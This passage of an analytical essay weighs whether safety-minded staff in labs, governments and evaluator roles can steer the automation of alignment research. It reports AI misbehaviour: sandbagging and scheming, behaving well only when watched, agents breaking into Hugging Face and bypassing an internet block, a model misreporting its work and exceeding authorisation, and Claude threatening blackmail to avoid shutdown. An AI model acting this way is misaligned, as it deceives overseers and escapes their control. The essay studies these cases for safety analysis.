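Carlsmith then drops the assumption that the AI is honest. An AI with hostile goals might sabotage its research or hold back its best work. This would undermine process-focused evaluation in particular, because the AI might behave well only when it expects people to check. Evaluators would then depend on examining the output, which is easiest for empirical work. He is therefore more optimistic about getting safe empirical research than safe conceptual research from an untrusted model.

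He still finds the idea frightening. If a lab's models turn out to be deceptive, he thinks it should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If it uses them anyway, it should check their work robustly, block other ways they could do harm, and aim to get enough research from them to rule out deception in later models.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training AI through debate can put an upper limit on the proportion of its outputs that are misaligned, provided the model does not deliberately underperform during training. Such deception can undermine debate as a method of evaluation, and debate training can't supply evidence that it is absent, so a judge would need that evidence from another source.

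Even so, Carlsmith believes people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. The AI only has to match top human experts, so evaluators don't have to judge superhuman work at first. Companies that want AI to do biology or improve their own models face many of the same evaluation problems and have strong commercial reasons to solve them. He thought it quite unlikely that the models available when he wrote were scheming. If AI that can do top-level research arrives soon, it may resemble those models closely enough to be honest too.

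Carlsmith also thinks that reaching this level mostly requires more of the empirical work that researchers already do. Once AI can do that work, it can run huge numbers of experiments on interpretability, oversight and deception, and the results can help people judge conceptual research. This seems to be the most important part of his case, but it leaves a gap. Researchers can test an oversight method on questions whose answers they know, but he admits that such answers are scarcer in philosophy or forecasting. Somebody still has to judge whether a method that worked on questions with known answers will work on the others, and that judgement is partly conceptual.

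### Research agendas as instructions for AI

People could supply some of the human judgement before the critical window. AI agents can use a research agenda to decide what to work on even if it is unfinished, though researchers sometimes drop a line of work because they don't expect to finish it before AI overtakes them. A good agenda would cover why the question matters, what would count as an answer, and which approaches have failed and why. When AI labour becomes abundant, a lab would then have more directions to choose from than its staff could come up with that month.

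This kind of guidance might have helped Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had sensible first ideas but judged poorly when to drop them and what a good answer would look like. This is untested because the teams deliberately withheld the approaches they had found promising. The agents might also have ignored the guidance, since they ignored even simple rules about exploration time and paper length as the days went by. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas gave their agents no advantage, but those ideas were about how to improve a benchmark score. A better test would repeat the persona experiment with the original team's working notes and have another expert grade both papers.

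An agenda can also be wrong, and because it is conceptual work, people may not find out until thousands of AI agents have followed it. Still, written agendas slightly weaken the argument for staffing, because someone who has thought carefully about what to study can influence automated alignment research without holding a post when it begins. Agendas help less with deciding whether to believe a result, because their writers can't anticipate every way an experiment might mislead.

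### Whether people go on checking

Premise 2 also requires people to use the judgement they keep. Ordinary software development gives some idea of what happens to human review as AI produces more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company set out to use AI to double its engineers' output, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. That rise includes the effects of other changes at the company. The paper's main estimate for AI's effect is about 1.5 times, though the exact size is uncertain.

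Over the same study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

None of this did obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may have been a formality, and some of the silent approvals may also have followed a careful reading. However, He and colleagues did not measure incidents or long-term maintenance problems, so their results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not slower harm.

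This evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, and the code was for customer-support software, so it is only indirect evidence about safety researchers. Reducing review seems worse for alignment results, however, because a lab that wrongly concludes a model is honest may notice nothing wrong for months, whereas customers complain when bad code breaks a product.

Frontier labs show signs of the same habit. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. They also point out that, by Anthropic's definition, Claude can "lead" a task without the human supervisor understanding the output.

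Their remedy is a kind of oral exam in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. If they did not understand the work well enough, the lab would have to pause releases that depend on it until they did. The auditors could examine a random sample of the research. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, they would need 90 audits for the same chance.

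The proposal would make it harder to sign off on work that nobody has read. It would do less to catch a bad inference, because a team could understand every step of the prediction agent's paper and still accept its conclusion. It also would not require people to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally knows. That is reasonable, since often nobody can, but in alignment research a judge may need that explanation. For now, premise 2 is better supported as a claim about who signs off on results than as a claim about who judges them.

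### The handover decision

While people keep control, they may be able to correct a mistaken approval. Handover removes much of that protection, because people no longer check each decision. Research can be automated without handover. Carlsmith's essay describes an arrangement in which AI does all the research while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as trusting AI with everything when nobody could contain it if it were badly misaligned. A lab could reach full deference one task at a time. For example, people might keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of AI could make them well.

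Trusting AI and putting it in charge can also happen separately. *Types of Handoff to AIs* considers it plausible that companies will approve the automation of AI research on evidence still compatible with the AI being deceptive. People would then be trusting the AI with their safety even if they still made every major decision. The paper also observes that someone might be confident that an AI will tell the truth and follow orders, and still not want it to decide everything.

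A judge who had to approve a handover would want several kinds of evidence:

- **Sabotage tests.** Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for labs to direct an AI to subvert their research, by sabotaging experiments for instance, and see whether the usual oversight catches it.
- **Performance on hard-to-check work.** Redwood Research wants the AI to be competent at conceptually confusing tasks and at strategic choices with little feedback. Graders could test part of this with unpublished questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did.
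- **Grounds for generalising.** The judge needs some reason to think that an AI that works honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't.
- **The effect on later models.** Redwood Research hopes that a sufficiently aligned and wise AI would make its successors more so, but is unsure how easy it is to reach that point.

Redwood Research recommends handing over to an AI only slightly more capable than the work requires, because a less capable AI is easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

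The judge would have to weigh all this against the danger of waiting, for example if a rival with weaker safeguards is close behind. Redwood Research estimates that, with a lead of about a month, the AI would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully. But that estimate assumes that the handover starts from a good position, and the judge has to establish whether it does. Ideally, safety cases would govern each step up in capability, but Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely and expects people to guess with whatever information they have.

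A handover may also be hard to reverse. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning. One reply to *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that if people want to be able to take decisions back, they must keep practising when their judgement looks least necessary. While the AI is doing well, nothing will force them to notice they are losing the skill.

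### If AI judges research better than people

A critic of the staffing argument could accept everything so far and reply that the problem will disappear as AI's judgement improves. AI reviewers already find many of the faults that experts find, and human reviewers often disagree with one another. Forethought makes a broader case for handing decisions over to AI, which it expects to make much better decisions than people on a range of important subjects. On this view, reserving the important judgements for humans would eventually make those judgements worse.

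A person who is worse than an AI at judging research can still be useful if she makes different mistakes. As an invented example, suppose agents produce 1,000 unsound results and an AI judge catches all but 50. A second AI that misses the same kinds of errors would miss the same 50. If a person misses 30% of unsound results and her errors are independent of the AI's, she would catch 35 of the 50. Her errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, because the results that fool an AI are likely to be subtle. If she missed 90% of them, she would catch only 5. She would also reject some sound results, which could cause a lot of delay if she checked everything, so she would do better to check only the few results that a lab is about to rely on heavily.

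People also have to decide how much risk to accept. An AI might estimate more accurately than any human that a model has a 2% chance of escaping control, but the estimate doesn't settle whether a company may take that chance with everyone else's lives. Forethought worries about AI locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans, so it would not necessarily leave such questions to people today. But people would first have to decide whether to give AI that authority, and they would need some reason to trust its moral judgement.

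The harder problem is finding out whether the AI is the better judge. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers recognised quality or just rejected everything, because both papers were bad. A proper test would include good and bad research, and people would need to know which was which without relying on the AI being tested. If the AI passed, it could take over routine checking so that human experts could concentrate on devising new tests, since old ones become less useful once their answers enter the training data. For tests on conceptual research, the experts would first have to agree on the right answers.

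## Influence over decisions inside an AI company

Good judgement about research makes no difference if the company ignores it. In the invented case, the head of alignment still had to persuade the head of research to wait. According to premise 3, the outcome depends on who holds those two jobs. The rival view is that competition, accidents and public pressure decide the outcome, and that almost anyone in the same job would do the same thing.

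### How much AI labour goes to safety

A lab in the critical window has to divide its AI labour between building stronger AI and protecting people from it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a lab with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. That could still be more safety labour than the lab had before, but the other 99,900 would be speeding up the AI development that the 100 were trying to keep up with. She noted that the labs haven't specified in their plans what share safety will get, and she expects them to face tremendous pressure from competitors when they have to decide.

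Wiblin had expected her to say the cause of failure would be alignment turning out to be incredibly hard. She considered that possible but less likely than labs not trying hard enough. He suggested that a lab might also fail by debating the change for so long that the window closes before any work starts.

Large companies rarely change anything abruptly, so Cotra hopes that labs will raise the share of computing power that goes to safety step by step. Anthropic's share was about 6% for one week in July 2026. Raising it to 50% in one step would take away 47% of the computing power that everyone else at the company uses. Raising it to 12% would take away about 6%, which a head of safety might persuade her colleagues to give up.

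The labs currently decide how much of their computing power to use for safety. Outsiders could force them to use more, though not easily. Wiblin raised the idea of a contract in which all the labs agree to devote, say, half their computing power to safety, but Cotra thought it would probably run into antitrust law. A statute would have to define safety research, and someone would have to ask team leads what they were working on.

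People inside a lab can influence its decisions if they have institutional weight, which can come from controlling computing power. Employees with little individual weight can act together, for instance by signing a letter.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never got anything close to that.

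Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year with a very large share at the end. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. Spread evenly, the 20% came to 5% of that amount per year, which would be only 0.5% of the total once OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold.

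In practice the team had to compete for compute in a quarterly budget, and could ask for more between budgets. Kahn's sources said that leadership routinely rejected these extra requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

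The team's leaders were Jan Leike, an experienced alignment researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman came back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get computing power after that. Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

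This looks like strong evidence for premise 3, since the promise and the research plan stayed the same while one man's standing collapsed. But another source told Kahn that the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, even a co-founder with a board seat and a public promise could not get the chips, and it is hard to see what a better-placed person could have done. Kahn's sources were anonymous and close to the team, and OpenAI did not comment. Leike still ran the safety team, but on both accounts that was not enough, because people above him controlled the budget.

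Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the rest of their team of about 25 researchers to other parts of the organization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change than most critics, though he granted that they had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may hear about decisions earlier, but she also gives up a separate budget that she could fight for.

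### Ten concerned employees

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers people with much less influence than Sutskever. He imagines a company that is in a great hurry, bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. It occasionally talks about AI risk, but only ten of its employees are really concerned that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe.

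This is far from the standard people usually have in mind when discussing safety cases. Shlegeris puts that standard at less than a 1% chance that a developer's AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries fairly hard to get around the precautions. He expects competition to rule out such caution at most companies, and thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a large lead.

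The ten have some freedom, because anyone at this company can usually go ahead and do what they want done. But they keep that freedom only while keeping them is less trouble than firing them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. They also can't ask much of colleagues or make their work harder, or the company will undo whatever they've done, though their own part can be as complicated as they like. The ten might, for example, have one AI read through records of what the company's other AIs have been doing and pass anything suspicious to a person. They could also collect evidence of danger to change the minds of the company's leaders, or do alignment research themselves. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, particularly if sympathetic outsiders developed techniques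 for them to use.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that doing almost anything useful affects other people's work, because the systems at these companies are complicated and even learning what another team is running means bothering someone. One reply was that the ten would mostly deal with AI used inside the company, and that Shah was generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. Shah accepted that the ten could probably review internal use after the fact, especially if their analysis also produced information the company wanted.

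People in the thread also disagreed about the 3%. By headcount, ten people out of perhaps 1,000 researchers would get 1%. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure argued that some of the team's projects, such as monitoring internal use, would be easy to justify on other grounds. Shah would start from 1% and lower it, perhaps to 0.3%, because the company would value the team's work less than its other research. OpenAI's record favours the lower figures. The Superalignment team was about 3% of the company's staff, and presumably a larger share of its researchers, but it reportedly got 1% to 2% of the computing power after the company had publicly promised more.

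If AI labour is proportional to computing power, these shares can be applied to the 100,000 AI workers in Cotra's example.

| Estimate | Share | AI workers out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's example of failure | 0.1% | 100 |
| Shah's guess for the ten | 0.3% | 300 |
| The ten's share by headcount | 1% | 1,000 |
| Superalignment, as reported | 1–2% | 1,000–2,000 |
| Shlegeris's scenario | 3% | 3,000 |
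| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 6,000 |

Even on Shah's guess, each of the ten would have 30 AI workers to direct. With 3%, each would have 300 and might well run out of time to check their results before running out of computing power. Shah did not think the number mattered much, since a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

He cared more about who the ten were. A very well-selected group might achieve something, but he saw no reason to expect the group to be well selected, and ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Someone conceded in reply that some of the ten would need more hustle and political savvy than is usual among AI safety people. On this point, both sides of the thread support premise 3.

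Another commenter listed ways the company could shut the ten out. It might keep information within teams, which Shah thought would happen in any fast-moving organisation of over a thousand people unless someone worked to prevent it. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or it might use AI to run its most important project with a tiny trusted group. This last possibility complicates the staffing argument, because the automation that is supposed to make a few people so important may also let a company do without them.

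### Measures that burden everyone

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a kind of measure that Shlegeris's ten people could never impose. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than its reviewers could vet them, and some of these environments rewarded cheating. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, asked their builders to test and repair them, and required every repaired environment to be recertified before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix.

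Also in early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, which would be nearly 3% of the company by a July LinkedIn count. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

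Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the engineers' move alongside the company's response to a series of accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, but the reorganisation had started almost four months earlier, as Fortune (2026) also reported. No public scandal forced the reorganisation, so it is good evidence that people inside a lab can redirect a lot of labour.

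It is weaker evidence that they could do so for alignment. Anthropic's newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and a theft would have seriously harmed the company. Defective training environments also make products worse. Moving thousands of AI workers from capabilities to alignment has no such obvious commercial return. The only detailed account also comes from Anthropic, which published it a month after the accidents, when it had reason to show that it had already been careful.

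In July, by contrast, the pressure clearly came from outside. The earliest of the accidents had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic agrees that the disclosure prompted its investigation. It then paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Shlegeris had written that many people at Anthropic would try to implement reasonable safety techniques, but they did not find this problem until after OpenAI disclosed a similar one.

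Some of the failures also happened well below senior level. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged defective training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Better reviewers would have prevented these mistakes, while a better head of alignment might have noticed the pattern sooner.

### The power to stop a model

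Labs have also written rules that are supposed to apply whoever is in charge. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls, but someone still has to decide when a model has reached that level. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the critical level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

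The policy clearly had some effect. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, and a company that required proof could have continued. But in the training work OpenAI analysed, most of the chips this freed went to other models. The rule could stop work on one model, but it gave nobody the authority to move the freed chips to safety work.

A company can also rewrite its rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition suggests competition was the reason for the change, but it doesn't show whether staff resisted. Yet Anthropic did pause some of its work after the July accidents. Those pauses were much narrower than the one it had pledged,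 but they suggest that a recent accident can influence a company's decisions more than a written promise does.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, gives the best support for formal authority. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that the company abandoned the launch after researchers flagged the behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

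OpenAI had several other reasons to hold back. One of its experimental models had accessed an Australian health database. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model from Astra, but the company had already stopped training and tool use for its most capable systems when the decision on Astra became public. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work would also have annoyed customers, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra.

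Still, "didn't quite" sounds like a close call. Jain said that any safety decision involves a trade-off, and the new model had improved in that it gave up less readily on hard tasks. Someone else in her job might have called that good enough. It is unclear from the reports who made the final decision, and therefore whether she could have stopped the launch if her superiors wanted it to go ahead.

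Her explanation was also about release, where she said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar. In the critical window, a lab could do great harm by letting an unreleased model do research. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. Whoever sets the pass mark, or can grant an exception, may matter more for automated alignment research than whoever approves a launch.

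Some decisions need not wait for a person. Fortune described a new OpenAI tool that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. In the incident of 20 September, the alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, so something other than an automatic pause seems to have ended it. If labs make such tools work reliably, they will depend less on an employee being awake and brave enough to act at the right moment, though people will still choose what triggers the tools.

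### What staff letters can do

The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 is the clearest case of employees changing a decision. The board used its formal authority to fire Altman, and the staff reversed the result within days. They could do so because nearly all of them signed and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the company stood to lose almost everyone.

The letter restored the chief executive and led to the Superalignment team losing its most influential member, so it was hardly a victory for safety. Collective action serves whatever most of the staff want, and a few trusted people in important posts have little protection if their colleagues turn against them. The views of ordinary engineers therefore matter to the case for safety-minded staffing, even though these engineers will never approve a model or chair a meeting about one.

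The staff letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, was much milder. It warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. It did not ask any company to slow down, and none of the signatories threatened to leave. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatories a day after publication and reproduced a count by Andrew Trask in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind's.

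The list also includes senior leaders, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jain signed too, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication. So did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Fortune (2024) reported his departure from OpenAI during that year's exodus of safety researchers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When management helps write a staff letter, it's difficult to tell whether staff influenced management or the other way around.

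Almost a quarter of the signatures on the copied list, 267 of 1,134, are anonymous. Some of these people may simply value their privacy, but others may have thought that signing could harm their careers even though their own chief executive had signed.

The Hugging Face break-in surely helped the letter. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the letter came out a week later. Organising more than a thousand people across rival companies probably takes longer than that, so the incident is more likely to have added signatures than to have prompted the letter. In early June, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to pause.

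The letter was worded partly to attract so many signatures. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling". He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would make the public think of models breaking out of test systems, while some signatories had human extinction in mind. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who signed it, was much blunter when he resigned in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

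The letter also contains an argument against premise 3. It says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. If Amodei believes this about the leading lab he runs, then putting a safety-minded person in the top job does not free the lab to slow down. This belief may be convenient for a chief executive, but Nolan's sources outside the labs said much the same. Premise 3 is more plausible for smaller decisions, since competition did not stop Anthropic from freezing its training environments for a month, or OpenAI from giving up a launch.

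Employees sometimes make demands of their own companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an earlier letter in which nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* made no comparable demand about how companies divide AI labour. Its signatories could ask their employers to publish, each quarter, the share of that labour that goes to safety and to explain any fall. Management could agree without waiting for a government or a rival, and Anthropic has already published the figure for one week.

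## Government staff and outside evaluators

The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* turned to the US government because they thought competition kept any one company from slowing down. Officials have options that lab employees don't. Depending on the law, they may be able to demand a company's internal evidence, test its models, keep a model off the market, or impose the same limit on every company. They can also brief the ministers who make the final decisions, or negotiate a slowdown with another country. In the invented case, the head of alignment had trouble getting six weeks for more tests because a rival was about a month behind. An official who could make the rival wait too would solve most of that problem.

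### What governments can do now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes the models behind Claude and ChatGPT. It can demand documents from a company, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

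But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, not those a lab keeps for its own research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the AI Act and a California law in mind, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working inside an OpenAI test, so a ban on selling them in Europe would not have prevented the attack. Nor would it have stopped them from gaining administrator access to OpenAI's own internal systems, an intrusion that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out.

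Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, test models under voluntary agreements with the labs but can't require a company to act on the results. They ran their first joint test in 2024, on a version of Claude. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, and it completed 36% of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks they set. Anthropic thanked them and said it looked forward to more testing.

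The newest American body has more political weight but no new powers so far. In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendation is due around 1 February 2027. The force will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents to the government, and suggest how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

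Other officials are using powers that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to disclose a lot, but probably not within a one-year window.

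New legislation may be slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If he is right, an official who already has a relevant power when automated alignment research begins could matter more than a legislator who would first have to create one.

### What officials need to understand

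Even when a lab publishes its evidence, governments need staff who can evaluate it. In July 2025 the UK institute criticised "scheming evaluations", which test whether a model will secretly act against its developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers were too eager to believe that chimpanzees had learned sign language. In one widely reported test, Claude threatened to expose a user's affair if he shut it down. Most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had deliberately closed off Claude's other options until it did something like this.

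Under premise 3, the hope is that officials will read the evidence closely and say where it is weak, as the institute's staff did. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took their report to show that the tests used "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". But a bad test for scheming is not evidence that models don't scheme. The researchers who run such tests defend them as a way to find out what a model can do under particular circumstances, which could be worth knowing even if the model rarely does it. A president who heard only Sacks' version would have a different idea of the risk from one who had also spoken to the institute.

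Sacks' successor, Clayton, has less technical experience than he did. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer, has no background in the tech industry. That need not disqualify him, since as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term he brought enforcement cases against crypto companies despite a generally pro-business approach. He could also hire people who can tell when a lab's evidence is weak, and Scott Kupor, another of the force's leaders, runs the federal government's personnel office.

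It is less clear how much these advisers could change. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted on keeping the United States ahead, and that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that slowing down could help Chinese companies. An adviser might persuade Clayton that a model is more dangerous than its developer believes, but he might still consider losing the lead more dangerous. This is the government version of the problem with a safety-minded chief executive. Who holds the post matters, but the posts that matter most for a slowdown are the president's and perhaps a few others, and recruiting AI safety researchers does not fill those.

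Enforcing a rule depends on technical staff at every level, which is why Cotra doubted that the United States could enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety.

Suppose the law requires labs to use 20% of their computing power for safety, and one lab currently uses 6%. The lab could move another 14% of its computing power to safety, or it could relabel existing work as safety. When Anthropic repaired training environments that rewarded cheating, it probably made the model both safer and a better product. A study of why agents lose track of long tasks could count as either safety or capabilities, depending on who describes it. An accountant could confirm that the computing jobs labelled "safety" add up to 20%, but only someone who understands the experiments could judge whether the labels are accurate.

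Labs and outside evaluators also want to hire the people who could do this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. Together that is at least $400 million a year from one partnership, and a government agency has to compete with it for the same staff.

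### Evaluators inside the labs

The money is for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They can watch a model during training, talk to the staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Earlier outside evaluators mostly tested models that companies sent them. Amodei proposed embedded evaluation in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. At the end of the month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

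This had some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. For the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

Anthropic has gone furthest since September. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices, though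 it can require narrowly defined redactions.

METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators had reason to expect worse terms, since Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over publication. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on the company's research speed, so readers had to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but still left them unable to check for themselves.

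Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will fund its evaluation work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

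OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is a set of four separate projects:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are testing whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice if they did.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It had proposed a much broader survey.
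- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out.
- **Goodfire** studies what goes on inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

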